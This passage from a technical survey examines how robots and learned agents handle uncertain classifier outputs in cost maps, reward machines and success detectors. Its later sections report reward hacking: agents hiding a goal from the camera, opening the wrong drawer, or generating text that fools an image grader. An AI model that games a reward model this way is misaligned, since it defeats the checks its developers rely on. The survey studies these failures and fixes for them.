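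Here n₀ is the weight of the prior. If n is nine times n₀, the network's prediction gets 90% of the weight. If n is close to zero, the result is nearly flat. A flat prediction represents the uncertainty better than a confident guess, but it isn't enough to keep a robot off unknown ground. Its average traction is about 0.5, so a planner using averages would prefer unknown ground to known mud with a traction of 0.3. EVORA therefore also penalizes any patch whose features are too rare in the training data.

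In one of the tests on real robots, a small car ran five two-lap races with each planner and setting on an indoor course with artificial turf and fake trees. The planner that used the average of the lowest 80% of traction values had the best times and finished every race. Planners that used the overall average or assumed full traction were slower and more likely to crash.

A four-legged Spot robot made three round trips outdoors through grass and bushes with each planner and setting. A separate test took it through vegetation much taller than any in its training data. Without the familiarity penalty, it got stuck and people had to steer it out, but with the penalty it needed no help and reached the goal sooner. Six trips per setting is a small sample, but caution made the robot less likely to get stuck in these trials.

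EVORA still receives the terrain as a hard label, along with the ground's height. According to the paper, the system depends on the segmentation network and may fail when lighting or seasons change. If that network confidently labels lava as grass, and the lava is as flat as the grass in the training data, the check for unfamiliar inputs won't flag the error.

### Uncertainty about the shape of the ground

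Some robots compute costs from the shape of the ground instead of from terrain classes. This removes the classifier, but the software can still discard uncertainty by settling on a best estimate too early. *ProTrav* (Zuo, Prágr and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cliff. The lidar gets no readings from beyond the edge, so the most likely surface continues flat, and the slope and step height computed from it look safe.

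Suppose the ground ahead is equally likely to be half a metre higher or half a metre lower than the robot. There is a half-metre step either way, but the average height is level with the robot, so a cost computed from the average includes no step.

ProTrav samples many complete surfaces that fit the lidar readings. It computes slope, roughness and step height on each, turns them into a cost, and then takes the mean and standard deviation across the samples. Sampling whole surfaces preserves the relationship between neighbouring heights, which sampling each cell separately would lose. The planner adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean.

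Zuo and colleagues tested two routes near a simulated cliff, with ten runs per setting. All four rows below use the same planning method.

| Cost the planner used | Success, route 1 | Success, route 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computed from the average surface | 20% | 0% |
| Mean over sampled surfaces | 80% | 0% |
| Mean + 0.842 standard deviations | 80% | 20% |
| Mean + 1.645 standard deviations | 90% | 90% |

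On the first route, averaging costs instead of heights produced most of the gain. On the second, the robot fell in all ten runs until the planner also penalized uncertainty. On simulated mountain terrain, where the lidar had a good view of the ground, every row of the table would read 100% if not for one much weaker baseline, although ProTrav kept the robot more level. That baseline used a different planning method, so we can learn little about uncertainty from its low scores.

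ProTrav also drove a real wheeled robot around a mound, down a ramp and along a course of about 125 metres, but these trials had no baseline. In one trial, the robot started too close to the mound and planned a route up it. A supervisor stopped the robot because the mound was loose soil, which offers little grip. A terrain classifier might have detected the loose soil, which cannot be identified from geometry alone.

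### What caution costs

Cautious maps can make robots slow or leave them without a route. On the rover's noisy maps, the planner that combined all the classes with CVaR found no route in 10% of cases, while the planner that used average slip always found one. In the speed-map simulation, setting β above 0.8 made the robot too cautious. EVORA's planner also did worse in dense simulated vegetation when it assumed very low traction, because its simulated movements became too short to find a way past obstacles.

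In *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation* (2023), Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues trained 16 networks to infer costs from expert driving and used the disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty. A full-sized all-terrain vehicle then drove a 1.6-kilometre course with a safety driver on board.

| Cost map | Interventions | Distance driven autonomously | Average speed |
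|---|---|---|---|
| Based on obstacle height | 7 | 1,465 m | 3.21 m/s |
| Learned, optimistic | 4 | 1,482 m | 3.25 m/s |
| Learned, average | 3 | 1,498 m | 3.29 m/s |
| Learned, cautious | 4 | 1,592 m | 3.14 m/s |

Learning the costs roughly halved the interventions, but the cautious setting did not reduce them further. With that setting, the vehicle drove 6% farther and 5% slower than with the average one. The learned maps differed by only one intervention, which is too little to rank them. Disagreement between networks trained on the same drives may also fail to reveal errors that they share.

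Caution is most useful when failures are serious and a safer route exists. On the ambiguous rover maps, switching from average slip to CVaR raised the success rate from 38% to 95% and lengthened successful trips from 24.0 to 26.4 minutes on average. The extra time is easy to justify for a rover that nobody can rescue. Caution is harder to apply when most of the ground is uncertain. In EVORA's outdoor test, a simpler planner with large fixed penalties for grass and bushes had trouble finding any route because the vegetation covered most of the area.

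Several systems adjust their caution for this reason. When the robot is trapped, STEP accepts more risk until the robot finds a way out. EVORA works better when it penalizes unfamiliar ground than when it treats that ground as impassable, because the penalty makes it easier to find a way around.

### The Tempe crash

In self-driving cars, labels also affect predictions of where other road users will go. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) reconstructs how the software had labelled her.

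| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
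| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path and usually treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for new positions to accumulate, the software predicted that an object labeled as a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane. Neither prediction had her crossing the road, though her successive positions would have shown that she was.

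At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian, whom it had classified as a stationary object. By 1.2 seconds, it predicted that she would be in the car's path, and the plan no longer worked. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres because it was concerned about false alarms. The car began to slow only 0.2 seconds before impact.

The software mainly lost information about her movement. Keeping her position history when the label changed would have helped even with hard labels instead of soft outputs, and Uber later made that change. The software also never labelled her a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The Safety Board gave the probable cause as the safety operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among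 the contributing factors.

Nothing in the car was searching for inputs that the classifier would get wrong. The crash is a case of lost information, not exploitation.

### Forecasting from class probabilities

A forecasting model can use all the class probabilities instead of a single label. Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, observed that forecasting methods usually received only the most likely class, even though the perception system often produced probabilities for every class. They built a forecaster that takes these probabilities as input. They also built a dataset of crowded traffic scenes that preserves the perception system's uncertain outputs.

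Suppose the perception system gives an object a 55% probability of being a cyclist and 45% of being a pedestrian. A forecaster that receives only the hard label "cyclist" predicts how a cyclist would move. If the probabilities shift to 45% and 55%, the label changes and the forecast switches abruptly to how a pedestrian would move. A forecaster that receives both probabilities can include both kinds of movement, so a small change in the probabilities need not change the forecast much. The planner can then slow down for a possible crossing before the perception system settles on a label.

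Ivanovic and colleagues found that using the classifier's probabilities significantly improved forecasts when the class was uncertain. Their tests measured accuracy on recorded traffic, so they don't show how much safer the method would make a car. As with other soft outputs, the gain largely disappears when the classifier is confidently wrong.

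## Reward machines with unreliable event detectors

A cost map scores each patch of ground separately, but some tasks need a reward that depends on the order of events. For example, a mining robot should receive a reward at the depot only if it dug up gold first, so its position alone can't determine the reward.

A reward machine keeps track of what has happened so far. It is a small automaton, meaning a set of states with rules for moving between them. At each step, a labelling function decides which events from a fixed list have just occurred. The machine's current state u and the set of events σ then determine its next state and the reward:

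next state = δ_u(u, σ)

reward = δ_r(u, σ)

The machine for the mining task starts in the state "no gold". Digging up gold moves it to "has gold" but gives no reward. Reaching the depot then gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. If the robot reaches the depot while the machine is in "no gold", it gets no reward. A robot that knows the machine's state and its own current surroundings can act well without remembering everything it did earlier.

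The labelling function is often an upstream classifier. *Reward Machines* (2020) assumes that its event detectors work perfectly, calls this unrealistic for many real problems, and leaves open what the next state should be if a detector sometimes fails. Errors can last longer in a reward machine than on a cost map. A terrain classifier that mistakes a ditch for road gives one cell the wrong value, but a false report of gold leaves the machine in "has gold" until the episode ends.

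### Three ways to track progress

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) replaces the perfect labelling function with a fallible classifier and compares three ways of estimating the machine's state. In the paper's running example, the mining robot moves around a grid. The four cells in the rightmost column contain gold, and two cells nearer the depot contain iron pyrite, which has no value. The robot can identify its position and the depot, but it cannot reliably distinguish gold from pyrite. It has only a fixed probability, for each cell, that digging there yields gold.

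The simplest method, which Li and colleagues call Naive, rounds each probability to 0 or 1, with a threshold of 0.5. One of the pyrite cells has a 0.6 probability of being gold, so the method counts it as gold. After digging there, the robot assigns probability 1 to the machine state "has gold" and heads for the depot with worthless rock.

Independent belief updating keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state of the machine. After each step, it adds up all the ways the machine could have reached state u:

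new belief in u = Σ (old belief in u′) · (probability of σ)

The sum covers every combination of previous state u′ and set of events σ that would lead to u. If the robot digs at a cell with a gold probability of 0.3, the belief in "has gold" rises to 0.3. If it digs there again, the method multiplies the remaining 0.7 by 0.7, so the belief rises to 0.51. After k digs the belief is 1 − 0.7^k, or 0.83 for five digs.

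The correct probability stays at 0.3 however often the robot digs in the same cell, because the cell either contains gold or doesn't. The method's formula treats correlated errors as independent, which would be right for k different cells with independent contents.

Temporal dependency modelling instead predicts the machine's state directly from the robot's whole history. In the mining example, this means updating the belief only the first time the robot digs at a cell. For larger problems, Li and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, on past episodes labelled with the machine's true states. Such a network can learn that a second look at the same thing adds no evidence.

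### What an ideal classifier would fix

Li and colleagues call a method consistent if, with some ideal classifier, its belief after every possible history would equal the true probability of each machine state given everything the robot has observed. All three methods are consistent when the robot can observe the full state of the world, because an ideal classifier could then identify every event with certainty. When part of the world is hidden, only dependency modelling is guaranteed to be consistent.

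The counterexamples work like a coin hidden under a cup. Suppose the machine moves from state A to state B if the coin shows heads, but the robot cannot see the coin. The correct belief in B is 50%, but Naive can assign only 0% or 100%. Independent updating can assign 50%, but it fails if someone then lifts the cup and reveals tails. The belief in B should drop to zero, but the machine has no transition from B back to A, so the method cannot reduce the 50% it has already assigned to B, whatever the classifier outputs next.

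However, consistency is a weak guarantee. The mining task counts as fully observable because the robot sees its position and the gold never moves, so all three methods are consistent there. Naive and independent updating still make errors because the robot's actual classifier differs from the ideal one.

Li and colleagues also prove that the choice of classifier does not change the best achievable behaviour, because the classifier's outputs depend only on the robot's history, which the policy could in principle use directly. The choice can still make a good policy easier or harder to learn.

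### Behaviour in four environments

The experiments used the mining grid and three larger environments, with eight training runs for each method in each environment.

- **Traffic Light.** A car fetches a package and returns home. If it ran a red light on the way, it receives a penalty when it gets home. Its camera faces forward, but it can also drive in reverse.
- **Kitchen.** A cleaning robot starts in the foyer of a house and earns 1 for leaving once three chores are done. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already, but the robot can't check without entering the kitchen. Opening the kitchen door and doing chores carry small costs.
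- **Colour Matching.** A robot car must touch the pillar whose colour matches a written name, then drive into a portal. There are 18 possible colours.

For these three, Li and colleagues trained the classifiers on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour. They also trained one agent that received the true labels and another that had a memory but no reward machine. The table describes what the agents typically learned to do.

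| Environment | Naive | Independent updating | Dependency modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | Digs up pyrite and goes to the depot | Digs repeatedly at the same cells | Digs at several different cells |
| Traffic Light | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Enters and does the chores | Stays outside the kitchen | Enters and does the chores |
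| Colour Matching | Solves the task | Solves the task | Solves the task |

The agent that used dependency modelling learned about as quickly and performed about as well as the agent with true labels in all four environments. The agent with only a memory made little progress in any of them.

In Traffic Light, the car cannot see the light while reversing into the junction. The chance that the light is red is usually below 50%, so Naive records no violation. By the time the penalty arrives, Naive's estimate of the reward machine's state is the same whether or not the car ran a red light, which probably makes the penalty hard to learn from. Independent updating retains the possibility of a violation, and the car learns to face the light and wait.

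Independent updating is the method that fails in Kitchen. At every step in the foyer, the classifier correctly gives each chore a one-in-three probability of being done. The method treats each step as a new, independent chance that the chore is done, so its belief that a given chore is done rises to 1 − (2/3)^t after t steps. After ten steps, that is about 98% for each chore and 95% for all three, while the correct probability that all three are done is still 1 in 27, or about 4%. The robot wanders outside the kitchen until it believes the kitchen is clean, and then has no reason to go in.

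Naive succeeds in Kitchen by luck. Each chore starts with a one-in-three chance of being done, which Naive rounds down to zero. It therefore treats every chore as unfinished, and the robot goes into the kitchen to look. If the chance had been two in three, Naive would have rounded it up to one and treated the kitchen as clean while the robot was still in the foyer.

More data would not have fixed these failures. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, Li and colleagues kept training the classifiers on data from the policy as it learned, so the classifiers were not facing unfamiliar behaviour. The foyer shows that even correct probabilities can produce a badly wrong belief if the designer combines them as if they were independent. An agent can then raise that belief just by looking again.

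Colour Matching is an exception to the idea that search leads agents to a classifier's errors. Only dependency modelling tracked the machine's state accurately on random trajectories, yet all three methods produced agents that solved the task. The classifiers were least certain when the car was at the edge of the distance that counts as touching a pillar. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents overcame this by driving closer to the pillars, which removed the ambiguity.

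Dependency modelling needs training data labelled with the states of one particular machine, so a new task requires a new model, and the model may be poor at recognizing rare transitions. The other two methods can use a general-purpose classifier. When Li and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o images of Traffic Light and asked about the colour of the car's cell, both methods tracked the machine's state nearly as well as they did with a custom classifier. The researchers used recorded trajectories for this test and did not train an agent on GPT-4o's labels.

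All the agents in these experiments received true rewards during training. The classifier affected only the policy's information about its progress, and the trained policy could run without access to the true labels. The inflated belief therefore misled the robot in the foyer but brought it no reward. A system that computes the reward from the belief would be more exposed to the classifier's errors.

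### Thresholds and beliefs

In *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024) introduced Prob-IRM, a system of this kind that uses independent updating but also has to learn the reward machine from experience. They tested it in OfficeWorld, a grid where an agent might have to fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on decorations.

Each event has a detector that either fires or does not. The agent uses Bayes' rule to turn this reading into a probability that the event occurred, based on the detector's error rates and how common the event is. Parać and colleagues compared this approach with thresholding, which treats an event as certain if its probability exceeds a fixed value.

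In a test on the coffee task, an event had an 80% probability of being real when its detector fired. Agents learned the task well with a threshold of 0.7, which accepted every detection, but learned nothing with a threshold of 0.9, which rejected them all. Belief updating also performed well, without needing a threshold.

The result was all-or-nothing largely because every detection had the same probability, so a threshold had to accept all of them or none. With a classifier whose confidence varies, a threshold that is too high would miss some events and keep others. The test also doesn't show that beliefs outperform a well-chosen threshold, since 0.7 worked. Belief updating doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it still needs accurate probabilities, which the agent computed from known error rates in these experiments.

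### Learning the machine from noisy labels

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari et al., 2026) extends Prob-IRM to neural-network policies and continuous environments. The agent is not told which events matter or in what order, but it gets an error-free label for whether each episode ended in success, failure or neither.

Prob-IRM learns a machine in four steps:

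1. It records the probability of every event at each step of an episode.
2. It draws ten possible sequences of events from those probabilities.
3. A logic-programming system searches for a simple machine that accepts the successful sequences and rejects the failed ones. Each sequence that the machine gets wrong adds a penalty, but so does each extra rule. The system can therefore ignore a few odd sequences instead of building a complicated machine to explain noise.
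4. If the machine's final beliefs disagree too much with the actual outcomes of later episodes, the system looks for a better machine.

On the coffee task and a version that added mail, Prob-IRM matched agents given a correct handmade reward machine, although it took longer to learn. This held when detections were 100%, 90% or 80% likely to be real. On a harder task, visiting four places in order, it fell short of those agents at 80%, which Parac and colleagues attribute to one difficult set of maps. An older method that learned reward machines without allowing for noise did well on all three tasks with perfect detectors but much worse with noisy ones.

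Prob-IRM also solved three tasks in WaterWorld, where the agent has to touch moving coloured balls in a given order. A recurrent network without a reward machine solved two of them more slowly and failed on the third.

At 80% accuracy, agents did well on sequences of up to three places, got worse at four and mostly failed at five. Parac and colleagues explain that clean examples of success become exponentially rarer as the sequence grows. If each reading has an independent 80% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct falls from 51% for three readings to 33% for five.

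In a further test, linear classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes replaced the simulated detectors. These classifiers made different kinds of errors on different events, as a real perception system would. Prob-IRM did only slightly worse than the agent with the handmade machine, but neither reached the best possible performance.

### When the belief sets the reward

Prob-IRM computes the agent's training reward from its belief. Success is worth 1 and failure −1, so the reward at each step, before any extra reward for partial progress, is

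reward = (rise in belief in success) − (rise in belief in failure)

This is the expected reward applied to the machine's transitions, and it has the same mistake as independent updating. If digging up gold were the whole task, the first dig at the cell with a 0.3 probability of gold would earn a reward of 0.3 and the second would earn another 0.21, although the robot had learned nothing new. Prob-IRM also ends an episode once the combined belief in success and failure reaches 50%, so it would stop after the second dig, when that belief reaches 0.51, as if the task were over.

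Parac and colleagues acknowledge the problem with an example from the coffee task, where 2 of the grid's 108 cells have coffee. When a detector that is right 99% of the time fires, the probability of coffee is only 65%, because false alarms from the other 106 cells are fairly common by comparison. If the agent stays where it is and gets the same reading twice more, its belief that it has coffee rises to 88% and then 96%.

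They report that this had little practical effect in their experiments. One likely reason is that the main OfficeWorld tests added noise only to the detectors for early events, such as finding coffee. The detector for the final event was perfect, so an agent could not raise its belief in success by standing in the wrong place.

The effect was visible when all the relevant detectors in the coffee task were noisy. At every step, false readings had a small chance of moving the machine straight from the start to success. Over many steps, these chances added up and could end the episode too early. Belief in success built up more slowly in the learned machine than in the correct handmade one, and agents using the learned machine performed better. An exact description of the task was thus not the best one to train on when detectors were unreliable and updating was independent.

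### Training without true rewards

In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) also trained the agent without true rewards, but they used hard labels from a classifier trained to give a yes-or-no answer for each event. The reward machine used those answers both to track progress and to compute the reward, so a false positive could directly trigger a reward.

Training on the classifier's rewards also improved performance under the true labels in both test environments, a grid of coloured shapes and a robotics simulation with drawers and boxes. On a task that rewarded the robot for each step it held up a red box, the trained agent received an average reward of 1,538, compared with 736 for the best example in the classifier's training data.

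For comparison, a recurrent network learned from the same data to predict the reward for each whole task, without separate events or a reward machine. In the robotics environment, agents trained on this network's rewards received high rewards from the network but almost none under the true labels, a clear case of reward hacking.

Breaking the task into simple events appears to have helped because the data had many examples of single events, such as opening a drawer or lifting a box. It had few examples of complete tasks, and none of the task of picking up three boxes in order. The network that predicted whole-task rewards therefore had much less to learn from, and the comparison does not show how well it would do with enough examples.

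The hard labels worked well partly because the events were easy to recognize. The agents could observe the colours and shapes in the grid, and the positions of the objects in the robotics environment. In the grid, the rewards computed from the classifier were almost perfect. Neither environment required the agent to act before it could observe an event, as the unseen traffic light and the closed kitchen did.

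## Success detectors and content classifiers used as rewards

A reward machine assigns a reward to each recognized event. A simpler design rewards a robot for reaching any state that a classifier labels a success. The designer then needs only pictures of the desired end state, such as a mug on a coaster.

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, describe the basic version. A user supplies images of success and failure, a neural network learns to tell them apart, and the robot practises with the reward

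reward = log p(success | image)

This reward uses the classifier's success probability rather than a yes-or-no label. A probability of 99% gives a reward of −0.01, 51% gives −0.67 and 1% gives −4.6, so the robot gets a higher reward for a clear success than for a doubtful one. The probability also often rises smoothly as the robot gets closer to the goal, which gives the robot useful feedback before its first success.

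The robot can still exploit the classifier. Suppose every failure image in the training data shows the mug far from the coaster. If the robot's arm happens to hide the coaster from the camera, the image is unlike any the classifier was trained on, and the classifier may give it a 99% chance of success. The robot then learns to hide the coaster. Using the classifier's probability as the reward doesn't prevent this, because the probability doesn't reflect the uncertainty that comes from an unfamiliar image.

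### Asking about the highest-scoring states

Singh and colleagues had the robot show a person one image at regular intervals and ask whether it showed a success. They added each answer to the training data and trained the network further.

A common rule is to ask such questions where the classifier is least certain, which here means a success probability near 50%. Singh and colleagues found that this worked poorly and instead asked about the image with the highest success probability since the last question. The robot seeks out high-scoring states, and only a state that scores as a success can be a false positive. A person's time is therefore better spent checking those states than uncertain ones the robot has little reason to visit.

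They combined the questions with VICE, an older method that treats every state the robot visits as a failure and the user's images as successes. If a wrong state scores well, its score falls as the robot keeps visiting it. But VICE learns what success looks like only from the user's images, so it usually needs many of them, sometimes several thousand.

The table gives success rates over ten trials on a real robot arm, which started with 80 success images for each task.

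| Task | Basic classifier | With questions | VICE | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The combined method needed 25 to 75 answers per task and at most about four hours of practice. The basic classifier failed on every task, even though its reward was soft.

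A soft output can also be nearly as abrupt as a hard label, because a small change in an image can move a neural network's probability from almost 0 to almost 1. To smooth these jumps, Singh and colleagues trained the classifier on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportion. This greatly improved performance on two of three simulated tasks and slightly reduced it on the third.

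### MURAL and the fit of each possible label

Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *MURAL*, address a different weakness of success classifiers. A well-trained classifier may give nearly every unsuccessful state a probability close to zero, so the robot cannot tell which of them lead towards the goal. MURAL gives unfamiliar states a higher reward with a method called conditional normalized maximum likelihood. The method asks how well the classifier could fit each possible label for a new state:

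1. Add the state to the training data as a success, retrain the classifier, and record the probability *a* that it now gives to success in that state.
2. Add the state to the original data as a failure instead, retrain, and record the probability *b* that it now gives to failure.
3. Set the reward to a / (a + b).

If the state is unlike anything in the data, the classifier can easily fit either label. *a* and *b* might both be 0.98, which gives a reward of 0.98 / 1.96, or 50%. If the state closely resembles hundreds of known failures, the classifier cannot label it a success without misclassifying those failures. *a* might then be 0.05 and *b* 0.99, which gives a reward of 0.05 / 1.04, or about 5%.

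The calculation is exact when the classifier learns about each state separately, with no generalization between them. Suppose the robot has visited a state eight times and the user's examples do not include it. Adding one success makes one label in nine a success, so *a* is 1/9. Adding one failure leaves only failures, so *b* is 1. The reward is (1/9) / (10/9), or 10%. In general, for a state with N visits and G appearances among the success examples,

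reward = (G + 1) / (N + G + 2)

A state outside the success examples therefore starts at 50% and falls to 10% after eight visits and 1% after 98.

MURAL uses uncertainty to encourage exploration, whereas the cautious planners in Lavaland used it to avoid unfamiliar ground. MURAL gives an unfamiliar state a reward of 50%, which is much lower than the 99% an ordinary classifier might give it by mistake but much higher than the reward for a known failure. The robot therefore visits the state, and the reward falls if the state turns out to be useless. This works well in a simulator, where mistakes do no harm, but in Lavaland the robot would have to enter the lava before the reward began to fall.

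The exact method retrains a network twice for every state, which took 15 to 21 seconds per state in these experiments, or four to six hours for a round of 1,000 states. MURAL first trains a network that can adapt to an added example in a single step. This cut the time to about 0.009 seconds per state, and to 39 to 74 seconds per round including this initial training.

Li and colleagues tested MURAL on seven simulated tasks, including mazes, a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a robotic hand. MURAL learned faster than VICE and often reached a higher success rate. In one maze, VICE got stuck at a point close to the goal in a straight line but on the wrong side of a wall, while MURAL found the way around. MURAL had visited only about 70% of the maze by the end of training, because the success examples also steered it towards the goal. When the researchers scrambled the maze's coordinates so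 that nearby states no longer looked similar, MURAL still solved it but was less effective.

These results concern exploration. Li and colleagues did not measure how often the classifier gave false positives, and VICE, the main baseline, already had some protection against exploitation of the classifier.

### Vision-language models as success detectors

The classifiers in both papers had to learn each task from scratch. Newer success detectors are often vision-language models, which accept both images and text, so one model can judge many tasks from a video and a written instruction.

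Chen (2026) trained a success detector in *RoboJev* on about 52,600 robot recordings. The detector receives an instruction and ten frames from the main camera, then computes a probability of success from the scores it gives to the words "true" and "false". On 268 new recordings of a familiar type of robot, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 95.2%, and its probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about 3 percentage points on average. On 459 recordings from unfamiliar labs and robots, balanced accuracy fell to 78.2% and the average difference grew to about 15 points.

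The probabilities for the unfamiliar recordings were often too low. A reward based on them would tend to undervalue real successes, although it could still overvalue some failures. Chen has not yet trained a robot with RoboJev's scores, and training could make their calibration worse.

In some systems, the detector's uncertainty is clearly useful. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) improved a robot's policy by training it to imitate simulated attempts that a vision-language model judged successful. A video model generated the attempts. In a comparison with human labels for 40 attempts, the judge's yes-or-no answers passed 8 of the 18 failures. Accepting an attempt only if the probability of "yes" exceeded 80% substantially reduced the false positives, because the judge had given some of those failures lower probabilities that its yes-or-no answers hid.

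After two rounds of training with this filter, the robot's average success rate on five real tasks rose from 46% to 86.8%. A policy that imitated only successful real attempts reached 75.2%. The difference measures the value of the simulated attempts as a whole, so the share due to the threshold is unknown.

*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) withholds the reward when the model is unsure. It compares short clips of the robot's behaviour with a video of one successful attempt. It estimates progress from the point in the video that matches best, and gives a reward only if the match is strong enough and the robot has got further than before. An unfamiliar state usually doesn't closely match any part of the video, so it earns no reward.

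The researchers compared one successful attempt at folding a cloth with one failed attempt. The failed attempt received half as much reward as the successful one with the confidence check, but 1.89 times as much without it. A single pair is weak evidence, but removing the check also slowed learning on the two simulated tasks where they tried it. A check that was too strict slowed learning too, because it blocked rewards for real progress.

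RARM had the best overall results on nine simulated tasks, where every method also received the true success signal. In a real two-armed handover, the robot succeeded in 14 of 30 trials after 30 practice attempts with RARM, and in 5 of 30 after practising with a plain success-or-failure reward.

Another way to avoid an all-or-nothing verdict is to reward partial progress. In simulation, *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) compared vision-language models trained to give a success verdict, a progress grade from 1 to 5, or a continuous progress score. Robots learned much more slowly from the model's success verdict than from either progress score. The five grades worked about as well as the continuous score, and both came close to the simulator's true success-or-failure signal. The model's errors in predicting success therefore did more damage than the coarseness of a success-or-failure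 reward.

A progress score doesn't measure the model's uncertainty. A grade of 3 means that the task looks half finished, whether or not the model is certain of that.

### What current detectors miss

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin et al., 2026) tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The evaluators included specialized reward models and general-purpose models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The best were good at ranking whole attempts. Given several attempts at a task, they chose the most complete one at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random choice.

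They were much worse at detecting when a robot undid its own progress. Given pairs of frames, GPT-6.1 Sol detected about 36% of these setbacks, and only a third of the setbacks it reported were real. General-purpose models detected dropped objects fairly often but missed most objects put in the wrong place. Liang and colleagues suggest that a drop looks like a setback, while a wrong placement looks like progress unless the model checks it against the instruction.

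None of the evaluators had an output for insufficient evidence. When the camera did not show the task, most models that compared pairs of frames still gave scores that indicated progress. Models that received the whole sequence kept their scores nearly constant, which is better but not an explicit warning. The wording of the question and the choice of frames therefore affect whether any uncertainty reaches the reward.

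A model that ranks attempts well is good enough for picking the best of a few recorded ones, but a robot trained on its scores can find and repeat the cases the model gets wrong.

### Robots that open the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) show this happening in *CriticHack* even as a robot gets better at its task. They told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and trained it on the success probability from Robometer, a reward model for robots. They repeated the experiment with the 8-billion-parameter RoboReward model as the reward, and again with the simulator's true measure of task completion. Before training, the robot opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the upper drawer instead in another 14.1%. The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points.

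| Reward | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Judged by the success rate alone, training on Robometer appeared to work. Robometer also looked accurate before training, when it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But most failures were attempts that achieved little, which are easy to recognize. It scored a success above an attempt that opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time.

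The outcome follows from a standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. The best policy under that penalty multiplies the initial probability of each attempt by exp(reward / β), where β sets the penalty's strength, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With a strong penalty, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. Robometer gave successes an average reward of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, both above the overall average of 0.32.

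As a rough illustration, if every attempt received the average reward of its type and β were 0.5, the share of successes would rise from 17% to 30% and the share of wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. Both would replace attempts that achieved little. The wrong-drawer failures would become more common even though Robometer rates them slightly lower than successes.

Soft outputs would not have solved the problem, since both reward models already used them. RoboReward gave both successes and wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.95, so it was confidently wrong about the failures. Robometer's average of 0.61 for the failures looks less certain, but its average for successes was almost the same. A threshold does not help either. Robometer's published training method ends an attempt as a success when the probability exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, 89% of wrong-drawer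 failures passed this test, compared with 73% of successes.

The effect also appeared on a real robot arm. In 120 trials per condition, the initial policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time. The rate rose to 24.2% for policies trained in simulation on Robometer and to 10.0% for those trained on true completion.

Luo and colleagues propose running the initial policy before training, labeling the outcomes, and comparing the average reward for wrong-object failures with the average for the attempts those failures could replace. This check needed between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It was correct in all nine of their studies, including seven whose outcomes they predicted before training. It can only detect failures that someone has thought to label and that the initial policy already produces.

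They also found a fix that needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, the program returns every object the instruction does not name to its original place, renders the images again and scores the new images with Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer then earns nothing, because the new images show that drawer in its starting position. With this reward, successes rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as with true completion. When the robot had to stack a particular cube, ordinary Robometer training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69%, while training with the fix eliminated them. The fix requires a simulator that can move objects back, but the resulting policies also worked on the real arm.

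### Image generators that write the answer

The same kind of exploit appears when the classifier judges generated images. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) used LLaVA, a vision-language model, to reward an image generator for matching its prompts. When the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write something like the number in the image instead of drawing that many animals. One image showed eight turtles beneath garbled lettering that resembled "six turtles".

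LLaVA treated the lettering as evidence of how many animals there were. This error is closer to a confident mistake than to hidden uncertainty, so passing LLaVA's probabilities to the optimizer would help only if the lettering had lowered its confidence. A grader that located and counted each animal would remove this exploit, although the generator might then learn to produce shapes that the new grader miscounted as animals.

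### Toxicity classifiers

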